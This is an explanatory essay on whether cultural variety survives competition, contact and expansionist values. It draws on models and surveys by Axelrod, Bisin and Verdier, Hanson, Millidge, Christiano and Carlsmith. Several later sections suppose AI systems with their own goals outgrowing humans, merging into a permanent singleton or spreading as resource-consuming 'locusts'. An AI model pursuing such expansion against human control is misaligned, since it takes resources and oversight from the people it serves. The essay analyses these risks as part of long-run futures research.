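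Competition can also destroy variety. Tan (2026) argues in *The sterile society* that competitors tend to pursue simple measures that stand in for their real goals. Universities might all chase the same rankings, for example, and drop whatever the rankings ignore. Those that pursue the measure most efficiently survive in the short run, but the variety that would have helped them adapt later disappears. Competition is therefore most likely to preserve variety if cultures can succeed in different ways. If a single measure, such as military strength, decides every contest, it will push them all in the same direction.

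### Selection without collapse

The simplest way to restore selection would be to let cultures fail as they did in 1700. If 1 per cent of cultures failed in each generation, a world of 100,000 villages of a thousand people each would have a thousand failures, affecting a million people. A world of 200 nations of 40 million people each would have two failures, affecting 80 million. The modern world would suffer far more, and it would learn far less from two failures than from a thousand. *Flattening the Curve* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues) notes that past crises typically brought massive loss of life, but also that some societies avoided the worst. A society that can learn from those examples does not need to repeat the crises.

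Hanson does not want to return to that world either. In *The End of Culture*, a post from July 2026, he sets aside both collapse and the division of the world into many isolated groups as terrible or infeasible. He would replace accidental selection with deliberate steering, which he says would require three difficult changes:

- People would have to learn how to monitor and manage cultures, perhaps starting with companies, which have a financial reason to stop their own cultures from decaying.
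- They would need more competent governments. Hanson suggests for-profit government or futarchy, his own proposal that voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them.
- They would have to care more about whether their culture lasts. Hanson considers this the hardest change. He suggests that a large society might instead adopt a concrete goal that a collapse would delay, such as having a million people live in space.

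In October 2026, Hanson proposed "directed culture trials" in a post of that name. He warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find new ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". *The End of Culture* describes one way to select among small groups without waiting for any to die out. Markets would estimate each group's future adaptive success, and the group's leaders would earn rewards when the estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell.

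Suppose a community of 10,000 people makes childcare free, and traders raise their forecast of its population in a century from 12,000 to 15,000. Its leaders would earn a bonus now, and other communities could copy the policy long before the century ended. But the leaders could earn the same bonus by making it harder for young women to leave. Such a trial would need a strong right to leave, enforced by someone outside the community.

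Nozick's framework also relies on many communities experimenting, but his communities shrink when people prefer to live elsewhere, while Hanson's shrink when they fail to sustain themselves over generations. A pleasant city with few children would do well by Nozick's test and badly by Hanson's, while a strict village whose members had eight children each and never heard of anywhere else might do the reverse. Using both tests would remove more bad communities than either would alone, but it would leave less variety.

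### Why the best competitor need not take over

Hanson worries that modern cultures face too little competition, while Bostrom worries about too much, since minds that gave up art and friendship might grow faster than those that kept them. Millidge answers the fear of too much competition in a December 2025 talk, in which he imagines trillions of AIs competing for limited resources.

Millidge begins with plankton. A great many kinds coexist, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, where one might expect a single best kind to have displaced the others. He gives several reasons why competition in nature so often produces variety. Returns usually diminish, so doubling an ability seldom doubles its benefits. Energy is limited, so an animal that puts more energy into armour has less for speed. Each species also creates opportunities, or niches, for others,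 as a tree does for the insects that eat its leaves and the birds that eat the insects.

The most important reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species becomes common, others gain more by evolving to eat, infect or avoid it, and its advantage shrinks. Something similar can happen to cultures. A city of traders grows rich while its neighbours farm, but if the neighbours take up trade too, everyone will have fewer customers and less food. Monks who live on alms need other people to earn money. Millidge also compares the process to politics, where weaker parties unite against anyone who threatens to dominate them.

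For example, suppose a culture's growth advantage over the rest of the world is g = 2 − 4x percentage points a year, where x is its share of the world. When its share is tiny, it outgrows the rest by almost 2 points a year, but this advantage shrinks by 0.4 points for every tenth of the world it gains.

| Share, x | Growth advantage, g | Change in share per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.6 points | +0.14 points |
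| 30% | +0.8 points | +0.17 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.8 points | −0.17 points |
| 90% | −1.6 points | −0.14 points |

If this culture starts with 1 per cent of the world, it reaches 40 per cent after about 320 years and then slowly approaches one half. With a constant advantage of 2 points, it would pass 99 per cent after about 460 years. The balance at one half is stable, because a small disturbance in either direction shrinks by half roughly every 70 years.

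### How competition can produce cooperation

Variety alone would not preserve what people value, since an ocean can hold thousands of kinds of plankton that form no friendships. Millidge therefore also argues that competition created many human values. A group whose members help one another can beat a collection of selfish individuals. Affection makes cooperation easier, anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist those who gain too much power. He regards liberalism as a later invention that also aided cooperation. It let people with different beliefs work together and helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

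Like Hanson, Millidge worries about periods when cultures face no pressure. He expects untested values to decay rather than flourish, because most random changes to a way of life make it work less well.

He names six conditions under which cooperative values tend to evolve. AIs might fail to meet some of them, and might meet others so completely that the values were no longer needed:

| Condition | Why it matters | How AIs might differ |
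|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain a bully | One AI could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from cooperation | Both sides have a reason to deal | AIs that each care about only one thing may have little to trade |
| Ways to prevent cheating | Honest agents do not lose out to cheats | AIs that could read each other's minds might have no need for norms against lying |
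| Memory and reputation | Agents that will meet again have reason to behave well | AIs may remember everything, but those that merge may have no separate reputations |
| Good communication | Agents can make and adjust agreements | Communication could become so close that separate minds merge |
| Limited ability to calculate | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | An AI might work out exactly when stealing would pay |

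In a world that failed the last condition, AIs might still cooperate nearly all the time, but only because each had calculated that it would not gain by cheating. Trade and peace could continue without anyone valuing honesty. A person who wants human values to last would consider that an important loss, even if the world looked orderly from outside.

The argument from human history is also incomplete. Competition produced kindness in humans, who lived in small groups and needed one another's help, but it also produced parasites, and wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. Millidge's six conditions explain well when to expect kindness, but they give little reason to think a future world would meet them.

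### Ecosystems and empires

The comparison with ecosystems is weakest where cultures can conquer one another. A predator that eats all its prey will starve, but a state that conquers its neighbour can keep the farms, tax the farmers and recruit their sons, which makes the next conquest easier. Suppose conquest also adds half a point a year to a culture's growth for every tenth of the world it holds. Its advantage becomes g = 2 − 4x + 5x, or 2 + x, which is positive at every share. The culture then takes over completely, even though the forces that previously limited it still operate.

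Conquest can feed on itself in this way, but Millidge argues that large empires are hard to manage, which is why the ancient Egyptians do not already rule the world. A pharaoh has to rely on generals, who may seize the throne, and tax collectors, who may keep the taxes. An AI could send exact copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. This would remove the main limit on the size of empires, and Millidge accepts that competing minds might then merge into a singleton, which he thinks would probably be permanent.

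Distance would still limit how far a single mind could spread. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so an AI that wanted to settle there would have to send a successor and trust it to keep the same values. If successors' values tended to change, the settlements would become independent cultures, even against the founder's wishes. A founder who expected this might decide not to send successors.

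On Earth, weaker cultures would have to rely mainly on defence and on one another. If one culture held 40 per cent of the world's military power, the others could defeat it together, but each would prefer to let the rest do the fighting. The strongest culture could also attack the others one at a time, or promise some of them a share of the spoils for staying out of the war. Species don't face this problem because they can't plan campaigns or bribe one another.

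## Does cultural variety survive contact?

A culture can disappear without anyone conquering it. If people trade, talk and marry across a boundary for long enough, each side may pick up the other's habits until no difference remains. The best corner of Ramsahoye's matrix, a shared framework of communities that are both distinct and open, depends on differences surviving this contact. Modellers have found several ways cultures in contact might stay different, but most of them have drawbacks.

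### Neighbours who copy one another

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1997), in *The Dissemination of Culture*, asked why any differences remain if people become more alike whenever they interact. His computer model has 100 villages on a square grid. Each village's culture is a list of five features, such as language, religion and dress, and each feature can take any of ten values, which he calls traits. A culture is therefore a string of five digits, random at the start. The computer then repeats two steps:

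1. It picks a village at random, and one of that village's neighbours to the north, south, east or west.
2. With a probability equal to the share of features on which the two already agree, the village copies one of the neighbour's other traits.

For example, one village begins as 82330 and its southern neighbour as 67730. They agree on the last two digits, so there is a 40 per cent chance that they interact. If they do, and the village copies its neighbour's first digit, it becomes 62330. The two now agree on three of the five features, and the chance that they interact next time rises to 60 per cent.

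Villages interact only if they have something in common, and interaction makes them more alike. Change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. In 100 runs of the simulation, the median number of surviving cultural regions was three. Fourteen runs ended with a single culture, and ten ended with more than six regions.

Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), which reprints the paper, gives the average number of surviving regions for other kinds of culture:

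| Traits per feature | 5 features | 10 features | 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

When each feature has more possible traits, neighbours are more likely to have nothing in common, which protects variety. Adding features has the opposite effect. With ten traits per feature, two random villages share nothing 59 per cent of the time if they have five features, but 21 per cent of the time with fifteen. Real cultures have thousands of features, so neighbours nearly always have something in common.

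Wider contact also reduces variety. Across all nine kinds of culture, an average of 3.4 regions survived when each village had four neighbours, 2.5 when it had eight and 1.5 when it had twelve. Surprisingly, large maps ended with less variety than medium ones. With five features and fifteen traits, about 23 regions survived on a grid of 12 by 12 villages, but only about two on a grid of 100 by 100. Large maps take much longer to settle, so spreading traits have more chances to dissolve the boundaries between regions.

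The only real-world comparison Axelrod found shows the opposite. In the Solomon Islands, small islands have a single language, and above 100 square miles the number rises by about one for every additional 190 square miles. Axelrod takes these figures from Terrell's 1977 study, which offers two explanations: languages drift apart on large islands, and large islands have more varied environments. Axelrod's model includes neither effect.

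Axelrod's model also preserves an unattractive kind of variety, because the cultures that survive side by side have nothing in common and never interact. The farmers, traders and monks in the opening example copy each other's music, and in the model one shared song would be enough to start a merger.

### What small random changes do

In *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence* (2000), the physicists Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani ran the model on larger grids and found a sharp threshold. With ten features, one culture takes over nearly the whole map if there are fewer than about 300 possible traits per feature. Above that number, the map freezes into many small regions. The exact threshold depends on how the starting traits are distributed, but the change is abrupt regardless. Near the threshold, a slight difference in initial variety could determine whether the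 map ends up with one dominant culture or many smaller ones.

The patchwork of cultures turned out to be fragile. Axelrod (1995), in *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model*, had already suspected that spontaneous changes might dissolve boundaries between cultures. Suppose a village with culture 11111 borders one with culture 22222. They cannot interact because they share no features, but if the first village changes at random to 21111, they share one and can start copying each other. These modellers call such random changes cultural drift, but Hanson uses the term differently.

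In *Global culture* (2003), Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues let a simulated map of cultures run until it froze, changed one trait at random, and let it freeze again. After enough repetitions, a single culture covered the whole map. A frozen patchwork of cultures is not an equilibrium in the sense used here, because small disturbances eventually remove it.

If random changes keep arriving, variety lasts only when they come often enough that new differences appear before the old ones have gone. In a world of N villages, a single change takes roughly N ln(N) encounters to die out or spread to everyone. If changes come less often than once in that time, the world has time to become uniform again after each one.

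The critical rate depends heavily on the size of the world. It is about one random change per 1,060 encounters for 200 nations that each change as a block, but about one per 180 billion for eight billion people who each change separately. People surely try new things more often than that, so on this model a world of free individuals would stay varied. But this variety comes entirely from cultures forming and dissolving, so it would not help a particular people who wanted their own way of life to last.

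Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025) reached a similar result in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, using traits that vary smoothly, as opinions do. Each trait is a number between 0 and 1, and neighbours treat two traits as the same if the difference between them is below a threshold. When copying is perfect, the population ends up with a few large cultures if the threshold is above about 0.08, and with many small ones if it is lower. When people make small errors in copying, large populations stay fragmented and never settle down.

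Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, found that cultural variety is much more robust if people respond to groups rather than to one neighbour at a time. Particular cultures then last longer, because someone who picks up a foreign custom is likely to drop it again if everyone else nearby keeps the old one. Flache and Macy conclude that variety between groups may last because groups can discourage their members from experimenting. Nozick hoped for variety both between and within communities, but in this model variety between communities depends on limiting variety within them.

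### Parents who resist

Nobody in Axelrod's model makes choices, and one reviewer told him that political scientists "were educated to hate" models like it for that reason. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, the economists Bisin and Verdier (2001) model parents who choose to spend effort on passing on their values. The parents do this out of what Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy": they care about their children but judge what is good for them by the parents' own values.

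The earlier example of a stable 60:40 mix came from this model. To derive the general result, let x be culture A's share of the population, let a be the probability that parents in A pass on their culture directly, and let b be the same probability for parents in B. If parents fail, the child copies a random adult, who belongs to A with probability x.

A child of A's parents then ends up in A with probability a + (1 − a)x, and a child of B's parents does so with probability (1 − b)x. Weighting these by the two groups' shares and subtracting x gives

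change in A's share per generation = x(1 − x)(a − b)

This is the share equation from the start, with a − b as A's growth advantage, g.

The parents choose a and b. Suppose a parent in A would lose V<sub>A</sub> if the child joined B, and that effort which succeeds with probability a costs a²/2. The effort makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have copied an outsider, which has probability 1 − x. The parent's expected gain is therefore a(1 − x)V<sub>A</sub> − a²/2, which is greatest when a = (1 − x)V<sub>A</sub>. By the same reasoning, b = xV<sub>B</sub>. The shares stop changing when a and b are equal, which happens at

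x = V<sub>A</sub> / (V<sub>A</sub> + V<sub>B</sub>)

With V<sub>A</sub> = 0.3 and V<sub>B</sub> = 0.2, that is 60 per cent. Cetemen notes in lecture slides on the model that this balance is globally stable, so a mixed population moves towards it from any starting point.

Contact with outsiders is much less dangerous to a culture in this model than in Axelrod's, because parents work harder to pass on their culture as it shrinks. But the model protects minorities too well. In it, a culture with 1 per cent of the population grows to half if its parents care as much about passing it on as other parents do about theirs. Many real minorities have stayed small for centuries, so something must hold them back, such as marriage to outsiders or a majority whose influence exceeds its share of the population.

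The result also assumes that outside influence comes from random adults. Axelrod suggested adding a broadcaster who sends everyone the same message, and a small change to the parents' model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that when parents fail, the child sometimes takes its culture from a broadcaster who always promotes B, and otherwise copies a random adult. Parents notice this and adjust their efforts. With the same values of V<sub>A</sub> and V<sub>B</sub>, the balance shifts as follows:

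| Broadcaster's share of outside influence | A's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 30% or more | 0% |

Culture A dies out when the broadcaster's share reaches 30 per cent, because its parents can keep at most 30 per cent of their children in the culture by direct effort, even when they are a tiny and very worried minority. If they cared twice as much, the culture would survive until the broadcaster's share reached 60 per cent.

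*Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions* (Bisin, Topa and Verdier, 2009) finds that when there are many cultures, two or more survive, and the survivors tend to be those least tolerant of other groups' traits. Fewer cultures survive when the groups differ more in their intolerance. A culture whose parents would be happy to see their children join another is at a disadvantage, even if its members live better.

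### Strict and permissive cultures

Adults can also change culture, and may have practical reasons to do so. *Coordination and Culture* (Carvalho, 2010) treats a culture as a set of limits on what its members will do. In one example, two friends want to meet at a bar, a café or a church. One is an atheist and won't go to the church, and the other is a teetotaller and won't go to the bar, but both would go to the café.

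They may still fail to meet. Suppose company is worth 1 to each of them, the café itself is worth 0.2, and the atheist's bar and the teetotaller's church are each worth 0.8 to the person who likes them. Meeting at the café gives them both 1.2. But if each has learned from past disappointments to expect the other to stay away, going to the café alone would give only 0.2, so each goes to their favourite place instead. Two cultures can get stuck in this pattern permanently, even though every member would gain from ending it. Carvalho shows that in a symmetrical case like this one, they spend nearly all their time in it if people value their favourite place over the café by more than half the value of company, as they do here (0.6 compared with 0.5).

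Strictness has a compensating advantage, because more flexible people have to adapt to it. If one guest at a dinner eats only kosher food, the host may cook a kosher meal for everyone. Carvalho then models a society where people can change culture freely, with two possible actions and three cultures. One culture allows only the first action, another allows only the second, and a permissive culture allows both. In the long run, the permissive culture and exactly one of the strict ones survive.

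A minority language can survive contact if its speakers become bilingual. Suppose some people speak only Welsh, some speak only English, and some speak both but use Welsh with one another. Anyone who prefers Welsh can become bilingual and still speak Welsh with other bilinguals, while also being able to talk to English speakers. People who prefer English have no reason to learn Welsh, because the bilinguals already speak English with them. The group that speaks only Welsh disappears, and the other two remain. This is roughly what happened in Wales, where almost every adult who speaks Welsh now also speaks English.

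Carvalho's result is encouraging for a world with open boundaries, because two ways of life survive even though everyone ends up able to deal with everyone else. But it assumes that people's preferences never change and that switching between ways of life takes no effort. Bilingual parents who find English more useful may stop speaking Welsh to their children, and the flexible group then becomes a step toward a monoculture.

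### Are national values converging?

Surveys offer a more direct test. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to the World Values Survey, which asked similar questions repeatedly between 1981 and 2022. If global contact were making everyone alike, the countries' average answers should have moved closer together over that period.

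Countries' values moved apart over four decades, most of all on questions about tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries in the same region grew more alike, which made geography a better predictor of values. Satellite television, cheap flights and the internet all spread during this period, so contact on that scale does not quickly produce a monoculture.

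Countries can also diverge while changing in the same direction at different speeds. If acceptance of divorce rises from 50 to 80 per cent in one country and from 40 to 45 per cent in another, the gap grows from 10 points to 35. It might shrink again once acceptance in the first country can rise no further. A widening gap is therefore consistent with eventual convergence, and forty years is too short to tell whether the countries will converge.

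National averages also don't show changes within countries. Thousands of distinct villages could merge into one national culture while the nations themselves drifted apart. Hanson's claim of a global monoculture is mainly about elites, and a survey of whole populations does not measure them separately. The survey is evidence against a stronger version of his claim, that ordinary people everywhere already share one set of values.

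Some differences last even when people move into the same society. Bisin and Verdier, in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, report widespread evidence that ethnic and religious traits persist across generations. In a study that Nunn describes in *History as evolution*, he and Paola Giuliano found that ethnic groups put more weight on tradition and kept their customs longer if their ancestors lived where the climate varied less from one generation to the next. This held even among the descendants of immigrants to the United States.

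Nunn explains the pattern with a model in which each person either copies the previous generation or works out independently what to do. Copying takes less effort but fails if conditions have changed. Suppose a right choice adds 1 to a person's payoff, a wrong choice subtracts 1 and the effort of working things out subtracts 0.3. If conditions have a 10 per cent chance of changing in each generation, about 74 per cent of people will follow tradition. At 20 per cent, about 42 per cent do, and at 30 per cent or more, nobody does. Faster change can therefore weaken a culture even if it has no contact with any other.

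### Languages disappear faster than values

The evidence from languages is gloomier than the survey. Lindell Bromham and colleagues, in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2022), studied 6,511 languages. About half of the roughly 7,000 recorded languages are endangered. Without more effort to save them, the rate of loss could triple within forty years, and about 1,500 more languages may have no speakers by the end of this century.

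The study compared dozens of possible causes and found that languages were in more danger where there were more roads and where people spent more years at school. Roads bring speakers of small languages into towns, and schools usually teach in a national language. Languages with many other local languages around them tended to be less endangered, so contact between small languages was not the problem.

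This fits the version of the parents' model with a broadcaster. A child has a strong reason to give up the language spoken at home if school, employer and government all use the same outside language, but no special reason to do so after hearing six small languages in the market. Counts of endangered languages do not prove the model right, but they suggest that the number of sources of outside influence matters more than the amount of contact.

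A culture can survive the loss of its language. Most Irish people speak English and still think of themselves as Irish, and Jewish communities changed their everyday language many times over two thousand years. But languages are easy to count, while a marriage custom or a way of settling quarrels can vanish without anyone recording it.

### Minorities that keep their children

The Amish and the Haredim, whose growth Hanson expects to continue, live among far larger populations and rarely gain converts. They grow because they have many children and most of those children stay. About 85 per cent of people who grow up Amish join the church as adults. With six children per couple, a little over five stay, so each generation is about two and a half times as large as the last. At that birth rate, the community would maintain its numbers even if two-thirds of its children left.

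The Haredim in Israel, a modern urban country, are growing slightly faster than the Amish. The Israel Democracy Institute counted about 1.39 million of them in 2024, nearly 14 per cent of the population. Haredi women had 6.4 children on average, and the community was growing by about 4 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in eighteen years.

Both groups have contact with outsiders. The Amish sell furniture to tourists and work for outside employers, and young people can leave before baptism without being shunned, though those who leave later may be. But both groups control what their children are exposed to. They run their own schools, limit access to the internet and often speak a different language at home. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, usually at about 14.

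These minorities show that a culture can trade freely with the outside world and lose few members if it restricts other kinds of contact. They do not show that it would still lose so few if it gave its children the education and information that a real right of exit requires. High retention can mean that people are content or that they have few other options, and one cannot tell which from the percentage alone. Sociologists have found that the more permissive Amish churches keep fewer of their children than the stricter ones, as one would expect if the barriers caused part of the retention.

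### One adviser for everyone

Language models could endanger small cultures the way some broadcasters do, because billions of people may ask a few systems for advice. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better on average, but those stories were more like one another.

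Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) found a similar effect between cultures. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions for finishing their sentences. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans.

Using several AI models may not do much to preserve variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Nearly all the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the study measured writing over minutes rather than values over years. It shows that models tend to give similar answers, but not that people who use AI come to want the same things.

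In Nunn's model, AI could also weaken tradition by making it easier for people to work things out for themselves. If conditions have a 10 per cent chance of changing in each generation, reducing the effort this takes from 0.3 to 0.1 in the model's units lowers the share of people who follow tradition from 74 per cent to zero. In practice, people who stop following tradition might copy the AI instead, which would replace many local traditions with one or two global ones.

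Conversations with chatbots can shift political opinions, so people can also use AI to change one another's minds. A missionary culture could use chatbots to reach every household on Earth in that household's own language.

A community could at least notice an open campaign and answer it, perhaps with a persuasive AI of its own. It might have a much harder time noticing the influence of an assistant its children had confided in since they were five.

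### How open can boundaries be?

Ramsahoye's "permeability" combines trade, migration, media and schooling, but these kinds of contact do not threaten a culture equally. Trade seems safest, since the Amish and the Haredim both depend on it. Personal contact with many different neighbours also looks fairly safe, judging by the small languages that survive among other small languages. The greatest danger comes from a single outside source that reaches every child, whether a national school system, a dominant entertainment industry or an AI model.

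This suggests that a common authority could limit how much of the world's media, schooling and AI any one culture controls, whereas in Alexander's archipelago each community decides how much foreign media to admit. Communities could then leave their boundaries more open, because no single outside influence would dominate. Small cultures might also train AI models on their own texts and customs, though most would need help to pay for it. The weakness of the limit is that people may all prefer the same source because it is the best, and the authority would then have to stop them from using it as much as they liked.

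A culture that teaches its children about the alternatives, gives them the skills to leave and does not punish them for leaving will keep a smaller share of them than the Amish do. It can survive if its families are large, if outsiders join or if its way of life is attractive enough. Many existing cultures would probably die out under these conditions, and a world with fully open boundaries would have to rely on new ones to replace them.

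None of this evidence covers enough time to settle what would happen over millennia. The survey covers less than two generations, and the Amish have existed for little more than three centuries. A culture with a growth disadvantage too small for any survey to detect could still lose most of its share of the world over five thousand years.

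## Do the most expansionist values win in the end?

In an earlier example, a culture starts with 1 per cent of the world and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. It holds half the world after about 460 years and 99 per cent after about 920.

The other cultures need not become poorer. Suppose they grow by 1 per cent a year and the expansionist culture by 2. After 920 years their share of the world's resources has fallen from 99 per cent to 1, but they are more than 9,000 times as rich as when they started. This is no loss to people who only want to keep their own way of life, but it is a nearly total loss to anyone who cares how most of the world's resources are used. However, the expansionist culture would by then be about 80 million times its original size, and long before that its members would probably have run out of unclaimed land and started to want other people's.

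The result depends on several assumptions. The advantage has to last, because a century of it would raise the culture's share only from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent. It also must not shrink as the culture spreads. But a type's success often depends on how common it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes for evolution and Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues for AIs. Rivals must not copy whatever makes the culture grow, or stop its growth by force or agreement. Once the free land has gone, the culture must also be able to take land that others defend.

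### Copying the winner

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) considers whether humans could keep their share of influence by copying the strategies of a competing AI. In one example, AI with its own goals controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. One might hope that humans would still end up with at least 99 per cent of the universe, and Christiano cites an argument for this by Jessica Taylor. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and equally good at gaining influence, then nothing distinguishes the AI from any of the groups, so each should finish with about 1 per cent.

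The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof that in certain games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. Applied to values, the idea is that people with good aims can do whatever their rivals do to gain resources, then use those resources differently. Bostrom feared that communities that hold festivals would lose to communities that reinvest everything. But a community that loves festivals could also reinvest everything for five centuries and hold its festivals afterwards.

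Assadi describes a plan of this kind and traces it to a 2012 proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman. It works only if the community eventually becomes safe enough to stop competing, and if its members will give up pleasures now for the sake of descendants they will never meet. The community must also still want festivals by then, and after a long period of competing, its members may mainly want the wealth they had sought as a means to that life.

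Taylor's argument also assumes that every group is as capable as the AI. People might not understand a superior AI's strategy well enough to copy it. If its resources then grew one percentage point a year faster than theirs, the AI would own half the world after 460 years, just like the culture with the constant advantage.

### Handicaps that agreement cannot remove

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this assumption in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?" He expects machines eventually to do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Human values could still compete if people rely on AIs to earn money and defend them, just as parents who are bad at fighting can hire a security guard and decide whom the guard protects. For the sake of argument, Carlsmith assumes that people can build AIs that faithfully serve them, and asks whether some values would lose anyway.

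Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two problems. One is like an arms race, in which two states may each spend a third of their income on weapons and end up no safer than if each had spent a twentieth. Both would gain from an agreement to spend less. Such agreements are hard to reach and enforce, but better technology may make them easier, and he is fairly optimistic about this problem.

He worries more about rivals who want what others are trying to avoid. He calls them "locusts", a word he came to regret. They are an extreme case of an expansionist value system, because they want to spread and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. If burning up a whole galaxy would get a fleet to the next one 1 per cent faster, a civilisation that wanted to live in the galaxy would refuse, and so would one that wanted to turn it into paperclips. These two could agree not to race. Locusts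 would burn the galaxy, and nobody could offer them a deal to stop, because they would not see its destruction as a loss.

Locusts are only one way in which copying a rival's strategy could fail. Carlsmith lists several others, which the table illustrates with examples from competing societies:

| Source of the handicap | Example |
|---|---|
| Moral rules | One state keeps its treaties, and its rival breaks them whenever it pays |
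| Concern about harm done along the way | The quickest way to build a fleet is forced labour, which only one side will use |
| Someone fragile to protect | One side has to keep humans alive, and the other consists of machines |
| Concern about what successors will value | One founder vets every new colony, and another doesn't mind what the colonists believe |
| Less persuasive ideas | One faith promises converts paradise, and another promises them only hard work |
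| Caution | One society debates for a century before settling space, and another leaves at once |

Good societies often have several of these handicaps at once. People sometimes answer that decency must be an advantage because liberal democracies have outcompeted dictatorships. Carlsmith replies that a hundred years is a short record from which to judge all possible political strategies. The record also comes from a period when states needed free and educated citizens for work that machines may take over.

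A questioner pointed out that a bad value system might have handicaps too. Conquerors who follow a strict religious code may refuse to break an oath, and a tyrant may worry more than a democracy about what distant colonies believe. Carlsmith accepted that his argument lets him choose the most dangerous of all possible rivals, a rival that may never appear. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, there may be no final winner.

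Carlsmith does not assume that a world of locusts would be worthless. Building spaceships would take great intelligence, which might always bring consciousness. The locusts might keep changing and specialising, and so be more varied than a universe of paperclips. They might even cooperate. But nothing would lead them to be kind to anyone too weak to be useful, and he thinks there is a serious chance that such a world would be terrible.

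### The price of stopping them

If nobody can bargain with locusts, the remaining options are to prevent anyone from creating them or to keep them weak. Carlsmith mentions a ban on making agents with such values, along with limits on reproduction, space settlement, new technology and military power. He finds all of this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because it was prophesied that one of them would overthrow him.

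Carlsmith worries that the controls would not work. A government that stopped selection between states could still face it among firms, ideas, cultures and the parts of large organisations. The government's own values might also drift towards expansion, since officials who want power for its own sake tend to get more of it. He also worries that the controls would work too well. People who ask for more central control usually imagine the best version of it, but they may get tyranny, or a world that protects its established powers, as guilds and monopolies do, and never learns anything new. He concludes that the best futures would still require a good deal of restraint, at least on locusts.

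For a world of many cultures, the hardest part of this policy is deciding whom it covers, as it was for Ramsahoye's federation. Another questioner pointed out that there are no locusts today and that the first ones would probably be only half-locusts. Missionary religions, most companies and many states want to grow, but nearly all of them also want to use what they gain for other things.

Rules about conduct would be much safer than a law against expansionist values. A rule that nobody may settle more than a certain number of star systems per century applies equally to communities that want to expand and those that don't, and officials can enforce it by counting star systems. It would also protect cautious communities from falling behind while they take time to think. It would not prevent persuasion or a high birth rate within a community's own borders, but these threaten other communities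 less if their land is secure.

A civilisation that restrained itself could still meet one that had not. Carlsmith accepts that the restrained one would then probably lose, or have to join an arms race. His best guess is that life is so rare that no aliens live close enough to matter.

### Futures that nobody chose

Locusts are an extreme example of what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition might do this by keeping one set of practices dominant indefinitely, or by changing what people want. The second danger matters to anyone who hopes to settle the large questions after a long period of reflection, because by the time humanity is ready to decide, competition might have replaced the people who were supposed to do so.

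Wealth and rapid technological change may be hiding the danger. Rich countries can maintain practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is that they tend to restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But people are rich partly because economies have grown faster than populations. If resources eventually limit economic growth and populations keep rising, incomes could fall back to subsistence, leaving little to spend on anything except survival. Technology also now changes too quickly for the fittest institutions to displace the rest, but they would have time to do so if it stopped advancing.

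But a civilisation could perhaps keep its values for as long as it wished, even if competition would otherwise have favoured different ones, if AI enforced its laws and people restored an earlier copy of the AI whenever the AI's goals changed.

A world government is the most obvious of the three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future, but it would have to last. Even a million years is only a small part of the time for which the Earth will support life. Strong coordination among many powers could also prevent such a future. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so nobody could keep the best spot or overfish it. They policed the system themselves.

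Larger agreements are harder to check. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write code that appeared to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads but secretly let a state cheat. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Assadi uses the contest to question whether rivals could jointly build machines to enforce their treaties.

The last condition is a strong advantage for defenders. Because farmers could not reach the Andaman Islands, hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life for thousands of years after farmers had taken over the mainland, without needing an agreement with anyone.

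Anyone who can put probabilities on these conditions can work out a minimum for the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither)

Someone who puts each of these at one half has to accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance. The minimum falls below 1 per cent if they give one safeguard only a 3 per cent chance of being missing and leave the other two at one half, or if they give each of the three about a one in five chance of being missing. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that humanity dies out first, the 12.5 per cent minimum falls to 10 per cent.

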